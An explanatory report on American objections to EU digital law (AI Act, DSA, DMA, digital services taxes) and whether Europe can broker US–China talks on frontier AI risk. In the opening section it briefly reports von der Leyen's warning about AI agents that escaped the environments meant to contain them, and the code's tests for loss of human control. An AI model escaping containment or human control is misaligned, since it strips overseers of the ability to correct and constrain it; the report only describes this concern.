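# American hostility to EU digital regulation and Europe's role in AI diplomacy

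## European brokering, EU digital law and the American objections

The European Union has some of the world's most demanding rules for digital companies, and most of the firms with the heaviest duties under them are American. Since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, his administration has attacked those rules as censorship, unfair barriers to American trade and a brake on artificial intelligence. Over the same two years, the dangers of frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time) have become a subject of diplomacy between the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all such models. Some Europeans have hoped that the EU could help the two rivals understand each other. Can it do that while Washington treats EU digital law as a hostile act?

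In her annual address in September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), warned of AI models that enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of models that improve themselves, according to Soares and Jahangir (2026) in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*. She also pointed to AI agents that had escaped the environments meant to contain them. Rivals have a reason to discuss these dangers, since a model released in one country can do damage in any other.

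### What a broker needs

A broker is a third party that helps two rivals reach an understanding by carrying messages, hosting talks, supplying expertise or proposing terms. Algeria did this in 1980 and 1981, when Iran held American diplomats hostage and refused to negotiate with Washington directly. Algerian envoys could talk to both governments, both accepted them, and Algeria's central bank agreed to hold Iranian money in escrow until the hostages were free. So a broker needs access to both sides, acceptance by both, and something to offer, but it does not need to be powerful or even strictly neutral.

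The EU has a fair amount of access through its constant trade negotiations with Washington and its trade dialogue with Beijing. On AI, the Spanish policy outlet Agenda Pública noted that Brussels and Beijing both signed the closing statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which seemed to give them a basis for cooperation.

Acceptance as a mediator is harder, in Beijing as well as in Washington. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen put the EU's trade deficit with China at €1 billion a day and promised to use every available tool to rebalance the relationship. *The AI summit that got derailed*, a November 2026 commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, referred to "the hollowing out of Europe's power" after EU leaders in Dublin put aside a discussion of AI to deal with Ukraine. The commentary is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think, but it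 does not suggest that China would welcome European mediation.

As a broker, Europe could bring a large market and the legal power to demand information from companies that sell AI models there, but it has little frontier technology. Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026), in *AI power play*, count 40 foundation models from the United States, 15 from China and three from all of Europe. Those figures date from 2024, but Euronews' *US vs China* (2026) found in October 2026 that the EU still lacked the chips, infrastructure and home-grown models to compete on equal terms. Experts whom the European Commission consulted on frontier AI discussed, among other things, how Europe could secure access to models developed by others. A broker with few models might instead offer skill in testing them, but Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Soares and Jahangir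 that Brussels still lacked independent evaluation of the most powerful systems.

The United States and China also have less need for Europe as a broker if they talk to each other directly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that after their 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a governmental dialogue on AI.

A credible interlocutor has a more modest role than a broker. It is a party whose views another government seeks, whose information it trusts and whose commitments it believes. The EU could be one for Washington without carrying messages to Beijing, but to broker on a subject as technical as AI risk, it would have to be one for both capitals. Softening its rules under American pressure might please Washington but make everyone else doubt that European commitments will last. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, argues that the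 EU's turn towards deregulation puts its credibility as a norm-setter at risk and could weaken its bargaining power in international AI forums.

### Ally, host, regulator or broker

European leaders have claimed several roles in AI diplomacy, and brokering between Washington and Beijing is not clearly among them.

The EU explicitly claims to be an American ally. In June 2026, after American authorities had forced the AI company Anthropic to block access to its latest models, von der Leyen told G7 leaders and technology executives that the US and EU "need to be strong partners in AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News. Reuters reported that she drew a comparison with aviation, where both sides test planes before flying them. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from a Brussels think tank on regulation, suggests that the two could work together to stop China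 from swamping world markets with legacy chips, the older and simpler kind. Taking the American side in this way is reasonable for an ally, but it would make the EU a strange choice of go-between in China's view.

Switzerland acted as host in May 2024, providing the venue in Geneva for the first government talks on AI between American and Chinese officials. In *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of von der Leyen's address, the European Commission promises to bring the main frontier laboratories together to discuss how Europe can support industry efforts to "pace the frontier", that is, to control the speed at which the most capable models advance. This would also be hosting, but the guests would be companies rather than two rival governments. Soares and Jahangir describe these companies as the leading American ones.

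The EU is most plainly a regulator. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* quotes von der Leyen from an earlier annual address: "We set our own standards, we set our own regulations." A regulator can learn a great deal about frontier models. It also has power over companies that the United States, one of the two rivals, regards as national assets.

The Commission's 2026 plans contain little about brokering. They refer to working with "like-minded partners" on model evaluation, verification and early warning, and von der Leyen named Canada and the United Kingdom. The hope that Europe might mediate between the great powers appears more often in opinion pages. The South China Morning Post's *The EU can play a crucial role in averting armed conflict*, which is about military tension, not AI, proposed a European initiative modelled on the Helsinki Process, the talks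 that eased relations between the Soviet and Western blocs in the 1970s. The nearest official equivalent on AI is European support for talks open to all. In July 2026 the EU spoke at the first United Nations meeting devoted to AI governance. *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes the meeting as a unique moment, and EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) also calls for an independent scientific baseline. Washington is unenthusiastic about the UN as a venue, and EPC's *The Paris Summit* reports that the American delegation at that summit objected specifically to a role for the UN.

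### The laws in dispute

American statements tend to group several European laws together. In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative accused the EU and some member states of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives". That phrase covers measures with different purposes and enforcers, including taxes that the EU does not levy and cannot repeal.

**The AI Act**, adopted in 2024, is the only one of the disputed laws written for AI. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk applications in areas like hiring and policing. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, provide information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

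Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. Their makers must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic sums that a computer performs. A common estimate multiplies a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by its training tokens (fragments of text), and the result by six. For 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

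6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

Such a model is well above the threshold. Its maker must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, require the maker to restrict or withdraw it. Makers can show compliance by following the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that delays and simplifies parts of the act. As Csernatoni points out, the act excludes national-security uses of AI. This gap matters for diplomacy because those uses are among the first things that two military rivals would want to discuss.

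**The Digital Services Act (DSA)** governs how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and risks to society. Platforms must let users report illegal material, give reasons when they remove a post and offer a way to appeal. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce risks to society, including harm to elections and public debate, and undergo independent audits.

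**The Digital Markets Act (DMA)** is a competition law for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, by ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes the law, lists the criteria for being a gatekeeper. A company qualifies if it has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a core service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Gatekeepers must open their systems to rivals in specified ways and may not favour their own products in rankings. The Commission does not have to prove that a gatekeeper dominates its market or that its conduct caused harm.

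**Digital services taxes** are national taxes on the revenue, not the profit, of large digital companies. France has charged 3 per cent since 2019, according to *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (Feng, 2026), a Chinese business news report.

| Measure | Maximum fine | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission, through its AI Office |
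| AI Act, banned uses | 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | Mainly national authorities |
| DSA | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | The Commission for the largest services, national regulators for most others |
| DMA | 10% of worldwide annual turnover, 20% for repeat offences | The Commission |
| Digital services taxes | No EU maximum; national tax penalties apply | National tax authorities |

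The fines so far have been far below the legal maximums. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million under the DMA, less than 2 per cent of the maximum for a company with Apple's turnover. Of the items in the table, only the rules for general-purpose models deal directly with the dangers that Washington and Beijing might discuss. The other disputes affect AI diplomacy because the same Commission that fines Apple also negotiates trade and houses the AI Office.

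### Transatlantic contact on AI before 2025

Before 2025 the United States and the EU disagreed about regulation but still cooperated on AI. Their main forum was the Trade and Technology Council, where American cabinet members and European commissioners met six times between 2021 and 2024. The council produced two non-binding documents, a joint roadmap on tools for measuring AI risk and a shared glossary of AI terms. ITIF says that the council ended in failure "after reams of meetings". That is fair if one expected it to settle trade disputes, but the glossary and the roadmap gave technical staff a common language.

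The G7 provided a second channel through the Hiroshima process, which Japan launched in 2023. The United States, the EU and the other members agreed on eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test models before release, monitor for misuse afterwards and share information about incidents. Much of this resembles what the AI Act later required of developers of systemic-risk models, so the United States now attacks some legal requirements similar to practices it endorsed as voluntary in 2023.

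The closest contact was between the bodies that test AI. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), opened a technical dialogue with the EU's AI Office in 2024. That November, the US government convened an international network of AI safety institutes for its first meeting, in San Francisco. The ten founding members included the EU but not China. Even so, the German Marshall Fund (2024) was already urging the US and the EU to show the concrete benefits of their partnership.

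On this record, the EU was a credible counterpart for Washington on technical questions but not a broker. Britain, which had left the EU, hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where China joined Western countries. Von der Leyen (2023), in *Remarks of President von der Leyen*, told the meeting to "act fast", but Britain made the politically awkward decision to invite China, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) credits it with acting as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. Any later loss of European influence therefore started from a rather low point.

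### The American objections

Critics of the DSA argue that it gives platforms an incentive to censor lawful speech. European countries outlaw some speech that the US Constitution protects, and the DSA requires platforms to act on it. The largest platforms must also reduce negative effects on "civic discourse", a term so broad that a cautious company could apply it to almost any political argument. A platform that fears a fine of 6 per cent of its turnover will remove lawful posts to be safe. If it applies the same rules worldwide, it will also remove speech in the United States that the US government could not forbid.

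Commission officials answer that the DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to other European and national laws and applies to services offered in the EU. The DSA gives the Commission no power to order the removal of a particular post, and it gives users explanations of moderation decisions and ways to appeal that they did not have before. These points are accurate about the text, but they do not settle how platforms behave under threat of a fine. That requires evidence of how much lawful speech disappears because of the DSA, and how much of that speech is American.

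ITIF makes the fullest version of the argument that EU digital rules discriminate against American firms. Five of the seven gatekeepers under the DMA are American, and American products account for nearly all of the services it covers. Gatekeepers must redesign products and share data, and they cannot defend a banned practice by showing that it helps consumers. Digital services taxes add to the burden on American firms, while their thresholds exempt most European ones. The fines are also large enough to look like a source of income. According to Feng, Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said in July 2026 that fines on Google alone exceeded 2 per cent of the EU budget.

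Europeans reply that the thresholds are based on size, not nationality. They cover China's ByteDance and the Dutch company Booking.com, and they cover many American firms because America has many giant platforms. The two sides disagree less about the facts than about whether a neutral rule with uneven effects counts as discrimination. Britain and Japan have since passed laws with similar aims. ITIF treats this as the harmful spread of EU regulation, but it is also consistent with regulators elsewhere being concerned about these companies' size rather than their nationality.

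One American objection is that the AI Act obstructs AI by imposing costs before anyone has shown harm. Critics say its compute threshold is a crude proxy for danger that catches more models as training runs grow, and that its heaviest duties fall on a handful of mostly American developers. They also say European caution slows AI elsewhere, because companies prefer to build one product for all markets, and American officials argue that slowing down gives China an advantage. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy of December 2025, quoted by the German Marshall Fund, criticised Europe's "failed focus on regulatory suffocation". The administration has also set up a task force to challenge AI laws passed by American states, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*

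Defenders of the act reply that it leaves most AI systems free of heavy obligations, and that testing makes people willing to use a technology, as it did with aircraft. Csernatoni adds that Europe's fragmented market, scarce venture capital and dependence on foreign cloud providers hold back its AI industry far more than regulation does. But Europeans are divided over the act in a way they are not over the DMA. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the EU economy called for strong enforcement of the DMA but blamed inconsistent and restrictive regulation for much of Europe's weak competitiveness. The Digital Omnibus on AI partly accepts this criticism.

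### Four questions for each case

Transatlantic relations have soured for reasons besides technology. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, argues that the two sides have moved closer on AI governance even as trust between them has drained away, and that the turning point for European officials was the White House's attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026. It would be easy to blame digital law for a silence that Greenland caused, or to see a silence where officials kept talking. The same four questions therefore apply to every episode from 2025 and 2026:

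1. Which law did Washington attack? A complaint about a French tax is a poor guide to American views on testing frontier models.
2. What did Washington do? A speech costs little, while a tariff, a visa ban or a formal investigation under Section 301 (the part of the US Trade Act of 1974 that allows retaliation against unfair foreign practices) commits the government to something.
3. How did Brussels respond? It could enforce the law as before, delay, amend, retaliate or offer a deal, and each choice affects whether others believe its commitments.
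4. What happened to talk about AI risk? The signs to look for are meetings, joint tests, shared information and invitations, compared with the contacts that existed at the end of 2024.

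## Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, February 2025

JD Vance gave his first speech abroad as vice president at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The summit was the third in a series that Britain had begun at Bletchley Park, but the French hosts had changed its purpose. *France's AI Action Summit*, a paper by Laura Caroli for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a shift from safety to "action", which meant investing in AI and getting more people to use it. More than 1,000 people attended, compared with the 100 admitted at Bletchley.

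### The argument of the speech

Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, spoke for about 15 minutes and began by changing the subject. He had come to talk about "AI opportunity", he said, and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". In his view such conferences are usually too averse to risk, and AI called for the opposite attitude. Restricting it now would paralyse a promising technology and help the companies already in the lead. He then gave four American priorities:

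1. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for countries and businesses that adopt AI.
2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, so the administration would pursue pro-growth policies. Vance hoped to see a "deregulatory flavor" at the summit too.
3. AI must stay free of ideological bias, and nobody would turn American AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship".
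4. AI policy would favour American workers, whom AI would make more productive and never replace.

Vance said America wanted partners, but that trust required "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it. He asked Europeans in particular to be more optimistic. So he accepted that there might be some kind of international rules, but objected to what Europe would put in them.

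Vance said the administration was "troubled by reports that some foreign governments are considering tightening the screws" on American technology companies with business abroad, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". His threat was vaguer than some summaries suggest, as he named no government or planned measure. He did criticize two laws already in force. He said the DSA burdened American companies with huge regulations on removing content and policing "so-called misinformation", and argued that protecting a child from a predator online was different from keeping an adult from an opinion that the government dislikes. He also said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, left small firms to choose between endless legal costs and the risk of massive fines, and that some had blocked European users to avoid that choice.

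The European laws Vance attacked by name at the AI summit dealt with platforms and privacy. He did not mention the AI Act, the DMA or digital services taxes. His general remarks about overregulating AI apply to the AI Act, but he did not object to testing models, reporting incidents or any other specific duty in it.

He also argued that heavy rules favour incumbents. He said that the people who most aggressively demand regulation are very often those with an established position in the market, and that governments should ask whether a safety rule serves the public or the company requesting it. The argument has some merit, since a large company can absorb compliance costs that would ruin a small one, and the GDPR is a fair example. It is weaker against the DSA, whose strictest duties fall only on the largest services, and against the AI Act's rules for the most powerful models, which few startups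 could afford to train. It also fits poorly with his warning about "tightening the screws", since heeding that warning would protect large American incumbents among others.

### The warning about authoritarian partners

The passage most relevant to brokering came later in the speech. Vance said that hostile countries had used AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, and that some had stolen the technology to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. He did not name China, but Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, understood him to mean Beijing. Vance said the administration would protect American AI and chips from theft, work with allies to extend that protection, and "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people".

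Vance then told his foreign audience that partnering with such regimes "never pays off in the long-term". His examples were surveillance cameras and 5G telecoms equipment, which authoritarian governments had subsidised and exported cheaply. Accepting such a deal, he said, meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would try to seize its information infrastructure. He finished with the Silicon Valley adage that if you are not paying for the product, you are the product. The adage fits the strong reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released free of charge the month before better than it fits cameras. Hallam notes that shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17 per cent after that release.

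Taken literally, this was advice about buying technology. It did not forbid governments to talk to Beijing, and Washington itself agreed to talks on AI in 2026. But a broker that offered China its expertise in testing models would be sharing sensitive knowledge, because methods for testing whether a model can help build a weapon also reveal something about how to get that help. American officials who took Vance's promise to "close pathways" seriously could object to this.

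Vance also said that the authoritarian state would harm its partner by penetrating the partner's infrastructure. If American officials believe that, they have a reason to share less with any government that works closely with China on technology. A go-between needs good access to Beijing, and officials who hold this view would treat that access as grounds for suspicion.

China made the opposite case at the same summit. Its vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, said that China was willing to work with other countries on AI security, according to PYMNTS. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written for the British defence institute RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh still saw a use for countries that could help the United States and China develop a common understanding of risks. His example was Singapore, which had done this on cybersecurity, though he thought it might now be harder. He also credited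 France and Britain with bringing American and Chinese representatives to their summits, but he did not suggest the EU as an intermediary.

### The unsigned statement

The summit produced a non-binding statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. According to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada, 58 countries, including China, signed it, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not sign, although both had signed similar texts at earlier summits.

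The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all the member states had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, five days before Vance spoke, so their support was not a reply to his speech.

Vance did not discuss the statement in his speech, so the more specific American reasons for not signing it come from reports about the negotiations. An official from a signatory country who was present told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off, according to the version of the article reposted in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. CSIS also mentions reported complaints about inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy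 humanity), environmental effects or the United Nations. The final text omits existential risk but includes the other two, so if that report is right, the United States refused to sign even though its demand on existential risk had been met.

None of these reported objections concerned a European law. The signatories mentioned the EU's work only in a long list that also included the G7, the OECD and UNESCO.

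Britain's reason for not signing was almost the opposite of the American one. A government spokesperson said that the summit's declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address harder questions of national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with in the text. A British AI trade association was pleased that the refusal kept open opportunities to work with American partners.

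### The European answers and the Munich speech

Ursula von der Leyen spoke immediately after Vance, who had already left. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (von der Leyen, 2025), she called the event "the third Summit on AI safety", the description Vance had just rejected. She defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people in place of 27 national sets, and said that safety was in the interest of business. She also promised to cut red tape and announced €50 billion for AI on top of €150 billion in private pledges. She did not mention the DSA or answer the charge of censorship.

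Bortoletto (2025), in *Von der Leyen’s “European way” to artificial intelligence*, thought that Brussels appeared to be aligning itself with Washington. Their positions were similar, but Vance's speech that morning was not the cause. Macron had said the evening before that von der Leyen would announce a strategy to "simplify our regulations", according to Oman Observer's *AI development ‘needs rules’, says Macron* (2025).

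Macron answered Vance more directly. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said shortly after the speech, and called for further work on international governance. In his closing address he too favoured less red tape, but argued that people would reject AI if they could not trust it. Vance held separate talks with both European leaders during the visit.

Three days later Vance took the charge of censorship much further in *Do not be afraid* (Vance, 2025), a speech to the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. He said he wanted to discuss shared values, and that the biggest threat to Europe came from within, not from Russia or China. Michigan Public's *Vance scorches European allies in Munich speech, lecturing them about democracy* (2025) reports that he accused European leaders of shutting conservative and right-wing views out of the democratic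 process. He also played down Russian interference in elections and criticised measures that make social media companies limit disinformation and hateful speech.

In Paris, Vance had presented the DSA mainly as a burden on American companies. In Munich he cited the policing of speech as evidence that European democracy was failing, a charge much harder to settle by negotiation. John Tasioulas, a philosopher quoted in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* on the Paris summit, argued that countries with different histories can reasonably set different limits on speech. If "America First" is a principle and not just selfishness, he said, it must allow other nations to put their own values first. The Munich Security Conference (2025) later described the Munich speech as a surprise to almost everyone and linked it to emergency meetings of European leaders. Those meetings were part of a wider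 crisis over the alliance and should not be attributed to digital law alone.

### The withdrawal of the AI liability proposal

On the day of the Paris speech, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed its AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The directive, proposed in September 2022, would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Once a victim had established the other elements of a claim, a court could also have presumed that the AI caused the damage unless the defendant proved otherwise. The AI Act tries to prevent harm in advance but gives victims no such help, as Cristina Frattone explains in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025).

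Suspicion of American pressure was understandable, because the proposal had seemed to be moving again. On 21 January, Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament in charge of it, had set out a timetable for adopting it by February 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). A consultation opened on 3 February, and Poland, which then chaired meetings of the member states, was interested in continuing. Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) called the withdrawal a surprise. LexisNexis' *EU to withdraw AI Liability Directive unless Parliament and Council commit* (2025) reported that the proposal had been added to the withdrawal list "at the eleventh hour".

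But the same LexisNexis report attributes the late addition to pressure from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's own digital chief, as part of a general effort to simplify rules. The Commission dropped 37 proposals in that programme and is unlikely to have rewritten the list in the hours after Vance spoke. The liability proposal was also already in trouble. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes a lack of interest among governments since 2022. In January 2025 Kosma Złotowski, who was preparing the opinion of Parliament's consumer protection committee, called adoption "premature and unnecessary" (Euronews, 2025).

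Virkkunen denied that the Trump administration was the reason and said the aim was to make Europe more competitive, according to Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*. Her denial is weak evidence by itself, because no commissioner would want to admit to giving in. The order of events is stronger evidence that the speech was almost certainly not the original cause. Commissioners may still have acted because they expected trouble over new AI laws, since Trump had been in office for three weeks and had already scrapped his predecessor's AI safeguards. Frattone allows that American opposition may have played some part, but notes that the proposal's prospects were poor before the summit.

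The decision to withdraw the AI liability proposal also remained open for months. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said the Commission could keep the proposal if Parliament and the member states showed they could make progress, according to Kroet's *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* (2025). Instead, the consumer protection committee recommended rejection in May, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission confirmed the withdrawal in July and made it official in October.

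Voss called the decision a "strategic mistake" that would benefit only big technology companies. The decision was also badly timed for Europe's reputation, because foreign governments saw the EU abandon an AI law on the day the American vice president attacked European regulation, and few would have studied the proposal's history in committee.

### Risk itself, or Europe's right to define it

In his Paris speech, Vance may have been rejecting AI risk as a subject. If so, the EU could no longer discuss it with Washington, but neither could any other government. Or he may have been rejecting Europe as the body that defines the risk. That would be worse for a European broker, because Washington could then discuss the subject with others.

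The transcript gives good support to the view that Vance was dismissing AI safety, but this cannot by itself explain a quarrel with Europe, because European leaders were retreating from safety too. Vance opened by setting safety aside and later said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The reported American demand to leave out existential risk also suggests that he was dismissing the subject. The French hosts were dismissive as well. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that the opening address treated existential risk as science fiction, that a new international report on AI safety was discussed in a back room, and that companies presented their safety plans in hotels around the city. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found that the word "safety" did not appear in the AI statement that the G7 issued that summer.

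Near the end of the speech, Vance described holding the sabre of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution, and compared AI to weapons that threaten people in the wrong hands and serve liberty in the right ones. He added that his argument did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window". He described the danger of misuse by adversaries but did not mention the risk of a model escaping the control of a well-meaning developer, which was one of the concerns at Bletchley.

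The administration's next actions fit a rejection of European authority better than a rejection of AI safety as a whole. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its new name in June 2025, his department kept it working on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Supporters interpreted the speech similarly. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, praised it as a rejection of "European-style" regulation.

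Vance had therefore narrowed the discussion and denied Europe the right to set its terms, but he had not ruled out further talks. Ó hÉigeartaigh saw a chance for talks confined to the security risks of the most advanced models, which he argued would threaten Vance's programme less than broad regulation would. He expected the American and British testing institutes to do this work first and to bring in other allies later.

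## American pressure on the AI Act

Vance did not mention the AI Act in Paris, but by April 2025 the US government was attacking it directly, starting with its rules for the most capable models.

### The letter against the Code of Practice

The US Mission to the EU sent the Commission and several European governments a letter about the Code of Practice, which independent experts were still drafting. The letter opposed adopting the code in its current form, according to *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025). The letter is not public, but an unnamed person described it to Bloomberg, whose story The Star ran as *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025). By this account, the mission called the code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause the entire rollout of the AI Act unless it addressed American concerns. Thomas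 Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that the letter had arrived.

The request was large given that the code is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it may face closer scrutiny under the act. Critics also argued that the draft created duties that are not in the act.

The Commission neither withdrew the code nor paused the act. It published the code on 10 July, about ten weeks after the 2 May deadline, and the act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned. In *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025), an AI Office official said that participants had asked for more time. The official had not noticed American companies pulling back because of the change of government in Washington.

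The code did become easier on companies as it was drafted. Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the first. Fortune (2025) reported that, a month before the letter became public, former negotiators of the AI Act feared the Commission was weakening the draft to please Trump. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained that the Commission had given a few leading American firms privileged access. The Commission had answered a similar complaint that spring by saying that everyone had the same opportunity to take part. American influence on the text is likely, but it probably came more from companies seeking a code they could sign than from the US government, which did not want one.

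### The safety chapter and its signatories

The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all makers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

A company that follows the safety chapter first writes a framework setting out how it will test its models and how much risk it will accept. It then examines each model for four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. If the results exceed the framework's limits, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It must also guard the model against theft, normally bring in outside evaluators, and send the AI Office a report on the model. It must notify the AI Office of serious incidents, within five days for a major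 cybersecurity breach and within two if the model has disrupted critical infrastructure.

The obvious weakness is that companies set their own limits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published frameworks of this kind before the code existed, so the chapter mostly allowed a regulator to check their existing promises.

The 21 full signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include all three, along with Amazon, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that it did not object to testing for catastrophic risks. It must show in other ways that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

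Meta refused to sign the code. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, had said in February 2025, before the American letter, that it would not. Meta claimed that full compliance would stifle its competitiveness, according to the German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025). Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories. The code therefore gives Brussels a working relationship with most of the leading American laboratories but no comparable one with their Chinese rivals, which is a serious gap if Brussels wants to act as a broker.

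At the end of July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said it was "unfortunate" that Europe was forcing American companies to sign its AI code of practice to reach its market (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'*). Companies must obey the AI Act to sell models in Europe, but they can decline the code, as Meta did. Those that sign can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Washington was now opposing a code that most leading American laboratories had accepted, though Google warned when it signed that the act and the code could slow AI in Europe.

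### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI. Companies were meant to follow technical standards that explain how to comply, but the European standards bodies had not finished writing them. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025) explains that the Commission wanted the rules to wait for the standards and official guidance, which would move the deadline from August 2026 to December 2027.

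The European Parliament preferred fixed dates and approved its version by 569 votes to 45, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Talks with the member states then collapsed, mainly over machinery and medical devices, but the two sides reached their provisional agreement in May 2026. They formally adopted the amendment before the original August deadline, and the final law kept the new dates for high-risk AI.

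| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
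| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus did not change the rules that matter most for frontier AI. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that it did not move the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. The duties for models with systemic risk also did not change.

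The amendment even gave the AI Office more authority, much of which will apply to American companies. The office now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

### Who caused the delay

Many observers held Washington at least partly responsible for the European Commission's proposal to delay parts of the AI Act. Heesen and Ekstrand (2025), in *EU proposal to delay parts of its AI Act*, wrote that the proposal followed intense pressure from technology companies and the Trump administration. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement* also listed the United States among the sources of pressure. The timing gives this view some support. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year postponement, and an Associated Press report carried by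 Courthouse News found no sign that Brussels would agree. Over the next four months the EU was trying to settle a trade dispute with Trump, who was threatening tariffs, and at the end of that period the Commission proposed a delay.

Still, American officials had complained most specifically about the code for general-purpose models, and the Commission left the rules behind that code in place. The delay helps companies that make machinery or medical devices or use AI in hiring, and many of these are European. If American officials had dictated the terms, the rules for frontier models would probably have been dropped first.

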